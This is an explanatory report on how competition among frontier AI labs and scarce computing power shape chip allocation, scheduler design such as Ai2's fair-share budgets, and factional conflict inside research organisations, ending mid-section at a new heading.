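# How competition between AI developers and scarce computing power shape conflict and safety practice inside AI labs

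## What are AI labs competing for, and why is computing power short?

Frontier AI labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The research group Epoch AI tracks five of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, which builds ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini; Anthropic, which builds Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. They compete to release the best model. To build and run their models, they all need very large numbers of specialised chips, and the data centres and electricity to keep those chips working. The industry calls this resource compute and measures it in chips, chip-hours, electrical power or money, depending on the purpose.

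Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Inside a lab, training new models, serving paying customers and safety research all draw on the same stock of chips, so when a lab allocates chips it also decides whose work goes ahead.

### What the labs want to win

AI labs compete most immediately for customers. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026 and amended it a week later, and the two documents give the most detailed public view of a frontier lab's business. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's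 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were worse in practice than its rivals'. That would suggest customers leave quickly when a lab falls behind. But this is only one quarter, and the newsletter Understanding AI raised another possibility, that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation.

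The larger prize is AI that speeds up AI research. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning that its models do more and more of the work of producing their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If a better model does help build the next one, a small lead can grow into a large one, which makes the competition a race in which each lab gains by moving faster. How strongly a lead would compound is uncertain, but Anthropic's managers think the acceleration could come soon. They told investors in the amended filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

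### Where the compute goes

A lab's chips do at least five kinds of work:

- final training runs, the long computations that produce the versions a lab releases;
- experiments, which include trial runs at smaller scale, the generation of artificial training data, and models that never leave the lab;
- safety research, which is work meant to make models less likely to cause harm, and which often requires training and running models in order to study them;
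- inference, which is running a finished model to answer users or do work for them;
- internal use, where the lab's own staff run its models, largely to write code and do research.

Labs do not publish how they divide their spending on computing power, so the proportions come partly from estimates. Using press reports of OpenAI's investor documents, Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and about $2 billion on inference. Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, so the estimate is loose. Epoch's total for all the final runs was roughly $500 million, a tenth of its estimate for R&D compute.

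OpenAI might have been unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested this on two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how many arithmetic operations each final run took and convert that into money:

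$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{peak operations per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for the main phase of training. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the chips they assumed takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $25 million.

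The final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. These percentages measure spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, experiments make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute money on something other than final runs. A final run is a single project that the whole lab depends on, while the rest of the money is spread over many smaller projects whose value nobody can know in advance, which leaves a lot to argue over.

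Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that served paying customers, as calculated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, while at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went to training, research and internal use, and most of the rest went to free access to Claude. The paying customers' share was at most 44% a year earlier. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI has shifted towards inference instead. Epoch AI put its 2025 compute at roughly half R&D and half inference, whereas R&D had taken the larger share the year before. Labs therefore do not seem to have a standard ratio to appeal to when teams disagree.

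Labs' internal use of chips is probably growing faster than any other use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding-agent work OpenAI's researchers run, at the prices an outside customer would pay, was recently doubling about every month. There is no comparable figure for safety research. Neither Epoch's breakdowns nor the published figures from Anthropic's accounts list it separately, and it is presumably counted under R&D.

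### What "short" means

A lab is short of compute when its demand exceeds its supply, and this usually happens even while its total compute is growing very fast. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. In the same filing, it told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*).

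A lab short of computing power has few options, all of them unattractive. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists tighter usage limits, higher prices, a lower-quality product, smaller models and cuts to R&D. By the time it was published, Anthropic had put stricter limits on the use of Claude at peak hours.

Labs have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since investors may read it as a sign of strong demand. Rental prices are better evidence. The hourly cost of an H100, a chip released in 2022, rose 60% in a year on one-year contracts, according to the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. The figure appeared in an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Rent on an ageing chip normally falls because newer chips do the same work for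 less, so a rise this large is hard to explain unless buyers cannot get enough of the newer ones.

It is less clear that the world as a whole is short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's latest generation of chips, if they all ran one large open model, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) per second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. Demand was perhaps 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. These ranges overlap, and Epoch stresses how uncertain they are. Epoch has also estimated that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, so part of a lab's shortage comes down to who controls the chips.

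### Why money does not end the shortage

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, but it was still short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors also lent nearly $50 billion towards a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Google and the chip company Broadcom guaranteed much of that debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest. Epoch concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth.

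The physical supply responds slowly to demand. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. These manufacturers have been through several cycles of boom and glut, and CNAS found that they invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. No buyer can now close the resulting gap by paying more. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity.

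Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The labs' spending can grow faster than supply only if they buy a larger share of the chips or pay more for each one, and they are probably doing both.

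Chips also need data centers with enough electricity. In 2024 and 2025, electrical power was a more common constraint than chip supply, and it remains a serious one for some companies. A usable site needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment, which take years to assemble, and site developers often deliver less than they announce. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Journal that some projects had been cancelled and others had turned out much smaller than planned.

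Suppliers have used the shortage to demand stricter terms. Customers could once rent a cluster of chips without a long commitment, but cloud providers now ask for contracts of several years, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. Frontier labs make much larger commitments. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and its compute and infrastructure commitments of all kinds came to about $895 billion in the amended filing. A lab that needs chips sooner pays extra. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute bill, and named this as a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

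Long contracts matter more because labs cannot predict how much computing power they will need. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its revenue grew more than tenfold over the year to mid-2026, which nobody could safely have planned for. Buying too much capacity is a worse risk than buying too little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in early 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if its growth forecast were off by a single year. A cautious lab therefore orders less than its most optimistic forecast would require. If that forecast comes true, the lab is short of computing power until the next round of capacity arrives.

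Better technology may not ease the shortage, because it also raises demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described this as a Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource may rise as it becomes cheaper to use. Global inference capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures, and demand for tokens about tenfold. Stronger models also increase the computing power each request needs. Once a model is good enough to work through a large body of code, users give it much longer inputs, and Epoch calculates that the same chips produce about one-fortieth as many tokens per second when each request carries 128,000 tokens of input as when it carries 8,000. The Journal reported that the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, caused a compute crunch that contributed to frequent outages.

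The shortage led Anthropic to seek computing power from its competitors. In late March 2026, co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk to negotiate a lease, according to people familiar with the matter. In May the two companies announced that Anthropic would rent more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, although Musk had publicly criticized Anthropic and his AI division sells a competing model. The Journal put the deal at up to $45 billion. By the time of the prospectus, the maximum was $120.5 billion, with payments running into 2029 and reaching about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. That monthly payment is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware noted that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX will then be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity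 within three months. Amodei also asked Meta for chips, but Meta decided against it for the time being, according to unnamed people. Anthropic's regular suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell models that compete with Claude.

### Why experienced researchers are scarce too

In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back one researcher, Noam Shazeer, who had left to start a company. The split of R&D spending helps explain how that price could make sense. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, someone who already knows can save a lab much of it. Denain and Wu observe that a competing company that learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost, and this applies at least as well to a person who changes employer. The supply of such people also grows slowly, because much of the relevant skill probably comes from running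 experiments on very large clusters of chips, which only a handful of organisations have.

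## How does a lab decide which teams get computing power?

Most evidence on how labs share chips among their teams comes from interviews with current and former staff, and from engineers at smaller organisations who have written about their own systems. In outline, executives divide the chips between customers and research, and research leaders then give each team a budget for a fixed period. Teams ask for more when something comes up that the budget does not cover. Scheduling software picks which jobs run at any moment.

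### From the executives to the queue

Executives seem to make the first split of computing power by judgement. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, has said that leaders focus on making sure Google DeepMind has the resources to build cutting-edge models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. Google told the newspaper that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing customers' present needs against long-term research. Neither statement includes a rule for striking that balance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team at the company has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about how to allocate it.

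A company can also change how it divides chips between researchers and customers over the course of a day. Runway, which makes video generation models, lends chips to its researchers at hours when few customers need them. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* describes five time windows, each with a schedule set in advance. The busiest runs from 8:30am to 12:30pm Eastern time on weekdays. The windows are long because switching a machine between uses takes 20 to 60 minutes. Larger labs could presumably use idle chips the same way, though a lab with customers on every continent has fewer quiet hours.

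Next, research leaders divide up the research share. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and later co-led the Google Brain lab, compared this job to managing a portfolio. A leader persuades people to gather around a few good ideas, moves resources towards the ones that work and disbands the groups behind the others. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI has held quarterly budget meetings, with "flex" requests for extra chips in between. Labs can hardly avoid allowing some requests between meetings, because a team with a surprising result two weeks into a quarter wants more chips at once, while a team whose idea has just failed has chips it no longer needs.

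At the lowest level, software called the scheduler runs the queue. A researcher submits a job, which is a program and a request for a number of chips, and the scheduler starts it when enough chips are free. Simply starting any job that fits favours small jobs. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* (2026) gives the example of two teams with equal priority, one of which keeps submitting small jobs while the other needs to run a single large one. Whenever a few chips come free, a small job takes them, so the large job keeps waiting.

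Schedulers can make room for large jobs by preemption, which means stopping a running job to free its chips. Lockwood, in notes on a paper about large machine-learning research clusters, describes a policy under which any job can be preempted after two hours. Large jobs can then start without operators first emptying a big part of the cluster, but the owner of an interrupted job loses any work since the last save.

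### What each method rewards

Labs can combine allocation methods. For example, a team with a central budget may still have to wait in a priority queue to run a job. The table separates the methods because each gives researchers different reasons to behave well or badly. Its entries on how researchers could game credit applications and time budgets are inferences from how those methods work, while the other entries on gaming draw on cases or examples discussed below.

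| Method | How a team gets chips | What it rewards | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central budget | Leaders grant an amount for a period | Work that leaders already believe in | Choosing or describing projects to match leaders' current priorities |
| Application for credits | Researchers propose a project and receive chip time for it | Clear plans and good proposal writing | Overstating the likely result, or asking for more than the project needs |
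| Internal market | Researchers spend credits at prices that move with demand | Thrift, and working at unpopular hours | Misstating needs, where the market covers several resources |
| Priority queue | Jobs with a higher label run first | Whoever uses the highest label | Marking every job as urgent |
| Reserved chips | A team has exclusive use of certain chips | Winning the reservation | Running fake work so that the chips look busy |
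| Time budget with fair shares | A team owns a percentage of chip time, and others borrow what it leaves idle | Saving time for the work that matters most to the team | Lobbying for a larger percentage |

Central budgets shape what researchers propose. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that people who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Google may want this, but leaders who fund only what fits their plans will see fewer proposals for other kinds of work.

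Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, used an internal market instead. Each researcher received credits to buy chips, and the price rose and fell with demand, according to Dai and another former Google researcher, Anna Goldie. Some people pooled their credits, or spent the credits of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Goldie remembered this fondly as a way for colleagues to bond and get something done.

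Luan was much more critical of the same market. He told Latent Space that a researcher who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. He thinks this is why OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google built anything like it, even though Google had invented the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Luan thinks Google should have given half of its chips to Noam Shazeer, an employee who was already talking about models with a trillion parameters.

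The market couldn't do that because, if all researchers hold equal credits and spend them all, a project that needs half of the chips needs the credits of half of the researchers. Such a market suits work by one person or a small group, but it gives nobody the authority to commit the whole lab to one large project. Luan's explanation is probably too simple, though. He worked at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT-3, and he was running a rival AI company when he gave the interview. The market also doesn't explain why Google's leaders didn't set chips aside for a large run.

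Reserving chips for a team avoids the bargaining, but it gives the team a reason to hold on to chips it isn't using. A lab can require proof of use, but people can fake that. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), a data-centre study that predates the current shortage, proposed a method of sharing that gives users no reason to lie about their needs. It cited real cases of cheating to show why such a method was needed. A search company had offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80% of the time, and users added loops to their programs that did nothing except raise measured use. A cloud provider had set separate quotas for two kinds of task, and users who found one quota too small disguised their work as the other kind.

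A better remedy is to let others borrow reserved chips. At Runway, teams keep guaranteed quotas, jobs from a shared queue run on whatever chips those teams leave idle, and the scheduler interrupts the borrower's job when the owner wants the chips back. The share of chips in use rose by more than 20 percentage points (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026, *No Idle GPUs*), so at least a fifth of an expensive cluster had been idle.

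### How every job at Ai2 became urgent

The most detailed public account of an allocation method failing comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that builds open models. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, describes about 150 researchers sharing thousands of Nvidia chips, in clusters of 88 to 1,024. Their work ranges from training language models to simulating robots. At any moment, they have outstanding requests for two to three times as many chips as Ai2 has available.

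Ai2 used to run a priority queue. Researchers assigned priorities to their own jobs and could mark a job as protected, which prevented the scheduler from interrupting it to make room for another. Each team had a limit on how many chips its protected jobs could hold at once. Unprotected jobs could go beyond the limit when chips were idle.

Researchers could mark any job high priority without penalty, and those who used a lower label waited longer. Eventually every job that the scheduler ran was marked high priority, so it could no longer use the label to rank jobs, and lower-priority jobs received no chip time. This is called priority inflation. No individual could stop it by labeling jobs honestly, because that only sent their own work to the back of the queue.

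Researchers also hoarded chips. Someone debugging a program needs a few chips immediately, tries a fix, and needs them again ten minutes later. The queue was far too slow for this, so people kept idle jobs running that they could connect to when needed. This "squatting", as Ai2 calls it, was a reasonable response to the long waits, but it made them longer for everyone else.

Protection also made work for the engineers, because protected jobs stayed on machines that had developed faults. On-call engineers spent most of their support-request time persuading owners to shut those jobs down.

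Ai2 admits that it was slow to see the common cause of these problems. It first tried to control priorities more tightly, then gave important projects exclusive use of certain chips so they could skip the queue. But teams were ready to run experiments at different times, so some of those chips sat idle while other teams waited. Ai2 concluded that it wanted teams to consider the cost of the chips they used, as an owner would, without reserving particular chips for particular teams.

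### How fair shares work

The method that Ai2 turned to is based on max-min fairness, an old idea in computer science. In its simplest form, each user is entitled to an equal share of a resource. If one of them wants less than that, the others divide the remainder equally. For example, if one of three users wants only 20%, the other two get 40% each. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that users gain nothing by asking for more than they need, and that each is sure of an equal share if they want it. Managers can also give users different weights, and the scheduler then divides the resource in proportion to those weights.

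Suppose that three teams share 1,000 chips. Team A has a share of 50%, Team B 30% and Team C 20%. In the first week Team C has nothing to run, because it is analysing its last experiment. Its 200 chips go to the other two in proportion to their shares, so Team A borrows

$$200 \times \frac{50}{50+30} = 125$$

and Team B borrows the other 75. No chip is idle, and nobody has had to negotiate.

In the second week, Team C comes back with a lot of work. A scheduler without a memory would give it 200 chips again, and the time it gave up would be gone for good. A scheduler that remembers past use sees that Team C is behind, and starts Team C's jobs first as chips come free. If Team C can use 400 chips for that week, then the other teams divide 600 in proportion to their shares, and the average over the two weeks matches the shares exactly:

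| Chips in use | Team A (50%) | Team B (30%) | Team C (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, Team C idle | 625 | 375 | 0 |
| Week 2, Team C catching up | 375 | 225 | 400 |
| Average | 500 | 300 | 200 |

This removes much of the reason to hoard, because a team that releases its idle chips builds up a claim on later ones. With reserved chips, it would get nothing in return. But if Team C only ever has enough work for 200 chips, it never recovers the lost week. It may also have to wait until a borrower's job finishes or becomes eligible for preemption.

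Schedulers differ in how much past use they count and what it affects. In NVIDIA's, each team can have a guaranteed quota, and past use only affects who gets the chips beyond those quotas. If the three teams' quotas added up to the whole cluster, Team C could catch up only when another team left chips idle. An administrator who wants teams to catch up faster has to set smaller guaranteed quotas.

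Sharing gets harder when jobs need several resources in different proportions. Ghodsi and colleagues' solution, Dominant Resource Fairness, looks at the resource of which each user takes the largest fraction, and equalises those fractions. In one of their examples, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. The first user's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so memory is that user's dominant resource. The second user's tasks each need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so the second user's dominant resource is processors. If the first user runs *x* tasks and the second runs *y*, the rule requires

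$$\frac{4x}{18} = \frac{3y}{9}$$

and the scheduler adds tasks until something runs out. The processors run out first, when the first user is running three tasks and the second is running two. Each then has two thirds of their dominant resource.

Ghodsi and colleagues compared Dominant Resource Fairness with an ideal market, in which both users start with half of everything and trade. The market uses the cluster more fully, but users can gain by lying. The second user gets about 55% of the processors when honest, but 60% after falsely claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task, which is enough for about 10% more work. Under Dominant Resource Fairness, the same lie gains nothing, and the second user still runs two tasks. This trick needs more than one resource, so it probably mattered little at Google Brain if the credits there bought only chips. It matters more where a cluster mixes several generations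 of chip. Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scheduler to share chip time fairly among users of such mixed clusters.

These guarantees cover only what a job needs. The scheduler has no information about a job's value, so the weights that stand in for that value must be set outside the scheduler.

### What changed at Ai2

At Ai2 the weights come from managers, who now hand out percentages of chip time instead of chips. The system works in four steps:

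1. Before anyone submits a job, the institute's leaders decide what percentage of the total each research programme should get, based on their judgement of its likely impact. Ai2 compares this to the way investors fund projects.
2. Each manager divides that percentage among the projects below. In Ai2's illustration, Program A gets 70% of the cluster and gives half of it to Project A1, which is therefore entitled to 35% of the whole, however long the queues are elsewhere.
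3. When a researcher runs a job, the time it takes counts against the project's budget. A job that no budget pays for can still run on spare chips, but the scheduler may stop it at any moment.
4. A job that a budget does pay for has a guaranteed minimum running time. Once that is over, the scheduler can stop the job and give its chips to another one.

The third step is aimed at the inflation. Under the old system, teams could claim the highest priority without giving anything up, and a protected job could hold its team's chips indefinitely. Now an idle job uses up its own team's budget, so it hurts the colleagues who are best placed to complain. The fourth step deals with the faulty machines, because every job on them eventually loses its protection and the scheduler can then remove it.

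*Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (PyTorchKR, 2026) summarises the results Ai2 measured over a 30-day trial. Teams received 98% of the chip time promised in their budgets, and the worst-served of the 15 team allocations received 90%. Before the change, one debugging job in ten waited two hours or more to start. That cutoff fell to 30 seconds, which removes the original excuse for squatting. Repairs that needed an engineer fell by 74%.

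The share of chips assigned to a job was 98% both before and after the change. The old system looked excellent by this measure because the measure includes chips held by parked jobs. A lab that tracks only whether its chips are assigned could miss severe hoarding.

Ai2's new rules also made some things worse. An interactive session, in which a researcher works on the chips directly, now has at most eight hours of protection, which researchers find less convenient. Large jobs also wait longer, because the free chips are scattered around the cluster in small groups. Ai2 is still investigating these delays, which would be a more serious problem at a frontier lab, where a single final run may need many times the chips that Ai2 has altogether. Frontier labs also have to serve paying customers, and their executives sometimes override a budget entirely, as when Google paused some research projects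 for about a quarter in 2024 to make room for a large training run. Ai2's results are good evidence that priority inflation and hoarding come more from the rules than from the researchers, since the researchers were the same people before and after the change, but they are weaker evidence that the same rules would work at fifty times the scale.

### What no scheduler can settle

Ai2 says the main result of the change is that it now debates how much chip time each project deserves when it sets the budgets, rather than case by case as jobs come in. This is an improvement, because people can see the percentages and challenge them before anyone's experiment is at stake. But the scheduler only enforces the budgets, so Program A will get its 70% even if it doesn't deserve that much.

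More data would help only a little. Ai2 notes that predicting the demand for chips would require knowing the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Predicting the chips' value would require the same knowledge. The people who know most about a project's prospects are usually those working on it, and they have strong reasons to sound confident. Leaders have to discount what they hear without knowing by how much. Two sensible research leaders with the same information could easily choose 70% and 40% for the same programme, and no measurement available at the time would show which was right.

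A well-designed scheduler also makes that choice matter more. Under Ai2's old queue, a team with a poor allocation could partly make up for it by mislabelling its jobs or parking a few of them overnight. Now that teams get almost exactly the chip time they are budgeted, a team can get much more protected time only by persuading the people who set the percentages.

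## Why does shortage turn disagreements over priorities into factions?

Researchers at any lab disagree about which ideas should get chips. Usually someone decides, and the people who lost the argument go back to work. A faction is a group whose members keep acting together, through one decision after another, to win resources or favourable decisions in competition with other groups in the same organisation.

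Research on organisations suggests several ways that shortage could produce factions. Most of this research predates AI labs by decades, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

### Spare resources keep rival groups at peace

In the classic account, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe a company as a coalition of groups whose goals remain in conflict. Managers can't hold such a coalition together with money alone, so they also make commitments about policy. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, gives the example of a business school dean who wins over most of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. That promise also determines what kind of school it will be. A lab leader who promises a group that its approach will get the next big training run is likewise trading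 a policy commitment for support.

*Content and process* (2023), a review of research in Cyert and March's tradition, names two conditions for conflict: groups have to make a decision together, and they have to differ either in their goals or in how they see the situation. Groups that share resources often have to make such joint decisions. For example, two research teams that never work together still have to settle who gets which chips if they use the same cluster.

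Organisations rarely resolve these conflicts for good. They attend to one goal at a time, separate the groups, or use slack (resources beyond what current work needs). Pitelis (2007), in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, quotes Cyert and March's view that a main consequence of slack is "a muting of problems of scarcity". A leader with spare chips can fund two rival approaches without saying which is better. Without spare chips, the leader has to rank the approaches, and one group learns that its work has lower priority.

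Spare resources prevent conflict between groups only if they are resources the groups want. A lab that is rich but short of chips, as Anthropic was in 2026, can offer a disappointed team higher pay, but that doesn't give the team the compute to run its experiment. Even a lab whose total compute is growing rapidly has none to spare if its plans have grown faster.

Slack may also make later conflicts worse. Cyert and March observed that it funds innovations that leaders would reject in harder times but that one group strongly supports. When the spare resources run out, these projects already have staff and a committed leader, but little support elsewhere. If that is right, a lab that goes suddenly from plenty to shortage should have worse conflicts than one that was always short. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI labs.

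*Content and process* notes that the theory also doesn't explain when managers will use slack to keep the peace and when they will use it to innovate. Pitelis suggests that managers tend to favor innovation when groups inside the company get on well and outside competition is intense. Frontier labs face intense competition, so even a harmonious one might use its spare chips for new work and keep few in reserve.

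### Power and merit in university budgets

People accept a ranking more easily when they can see that the winners deserved it, which is hard to see without a common measure of merit. A university dividing money between physics and French has this problem, and so does a lab dividing chips between robotics and language models. Researchers have studied the university case in some detail.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) studied how the University of Illinois divided its general budget, the money over which administrators had most discretion, among 29 departments over 13 years. They measured each department's power by asking department heads to rate it on an eight-point scale and by counting its seats on important university committees. Power predicted a department's share of the budget even after they controlled for teaching load, national rank and the number of faculty. Resources also depended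 on teaching load, but less so in more powerful departments.

In a companion paper, Salancik and Pfeffer compared four resources to test whether power mattered more for scarcer ones. The correlation between a department's rated power and the amount it received, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.58 for graduate fellowships, which department heads considered the scarcest. It was 0.56 for research grants, 0.36 for appointments to a centre for advanced study, and 0.15 for summer fellowships, the least scarce. They had predicted this pattern, though four resources at one university is a very small sample. After they controlled for objective criteria, the correlations fell to 0.25, 0.32, 0.18 and −0.60 respectively.

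A better test is to follow the same organisation from good budget years into bad ones. Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, did this for 30 budget units at the University of Minnesota. They sorted the years from 1964 to 1975 by growth in state funding and examined what predicted each unit's discretionary increase. The table shows standardised coefficients, which measure how strongly each factor predicted the increase with the other factors held constant.

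| Factor | Years of plenty (1964–70 and 1975) | Scarce years (1971–74) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous budget | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| Workload | 0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Change in workload | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Seats on university committees | −0.19 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Having an outside advisory board | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Matching funds for grants | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.22 |

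Hills and Mahoney found that units with more work got larger budget increases in good years. In bad years workload stopped mattering, and having an advisory board of outsiders mattered about three times as much as in good years. They concluded that coalitions are easiest to see in budget decisions when resources are scarce. But advisory boards were one of their three measures of power, and the other two don't support the conclusion. In the scarce years, committee seats had no detectable effect and matching funds counted against a unit. All the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation in either period.

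*Budget Allocation in a UK University* (Ezzamel and Bourn, 1995) compared a period of plenty with a period of scarcity and got a different result. Workload and power together explained a very high proportion of the budget allocations, but the effect of power didn't materially change when money became scarce. Even power based on outside connections didn't matter more during scarcity, which contradicts the strongest part of the Minnesota result.

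Other evidence is inconclusive. Pfeffer and Moore (1980) found stronger effects of power at the poorer of two University of California campuses, but two campuses can differ in many ways besides money. Chaffee (1981) found a smaller effect of power at Stanford than Pfeffer and Salancik had found at Illinois, possibly because Stanford's provost used explicit criteria to set budgets.

These studies are fairly good evidence that power affects budgets where merit is hard to compare, but weak evidence that shortage increases the effect. Some of the measures of power are also open to doubt, since a department head may rate another department as powerful because it has a large budget.

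### Why leaders can't simply ignore lobbying

The people who know most about a decision often have a personal stake in it. Milgrom and Roberts (1988) used this fact to explain lobbying without assuming that anyone is vain or dishonest. A personal stake gives people a reason to slant what they report and to spend time on persuasion that they could have spent on productive work, which economists call influence activity.

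Leaders often can't stop lobbying by ignoring or punishing it. *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) explains why. Suppose a company promises to promote its most productive worker. When the post opens up, the company would do better to choose the person most qualified for it. Workers expect this, so they work on their credentials at the expense of their current jobs. The company would like to commit to its promise in advance, but it can't while its managers keep the right to change their minds.

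Labs have the same problem with chips. A research leader can announce in January that the quarter's budgets are final. If a team produces a remarkable result in February, the leader will want to give it more chips, and probably should. Every team knows this, so each has a reason to choose work that will look remarkable before the quarter ends.

Leaders also depend on the lobbyists for information. Milgrom and Roberts gave the example of the US Congress, which must rely on the military for facts about military spending. Rivalry between the services, officers' career ambitions and genuine concern for national security all lie behind the same requests, and Congress can't separate them. A lab's executives are in much the same position when a team says its work is essential and asks for more chips. If they expect every team to exaggerate, they will underrate a team that reports its prospects honestly.

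Groups that are happy with what they have must also lobby to keep it. In late 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which paid large bonuses to its key people, and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts think the likely cause was excessive intervention, partly because Tenneco's other divisions may have coveted Houston's pay. Their explanation is a conjecture, but it illustrates why a division has to spend time defending anything that head office can take away. A research team with a generous chip budget would have to do the same.

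Organisations can reduce lobbying by limiting access to decision-makers or by changing the criteria for decisions, and Milgrom and Roberts argued that they should try both before using financial incentives. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) recommended limiting managers' discretion most tightly over decisions that matter a lot to the employees affected but little to the organisation as a whole. Parking spaces would be an example. Chip allocation matters a great deal to both, so a lab would lose more by limiting its managers' discretion over it. Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own income, which leaves less for the schools to take from each other, but a research team inside a lab usually has no income of its own.

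### A threat can move decisions to fewer people

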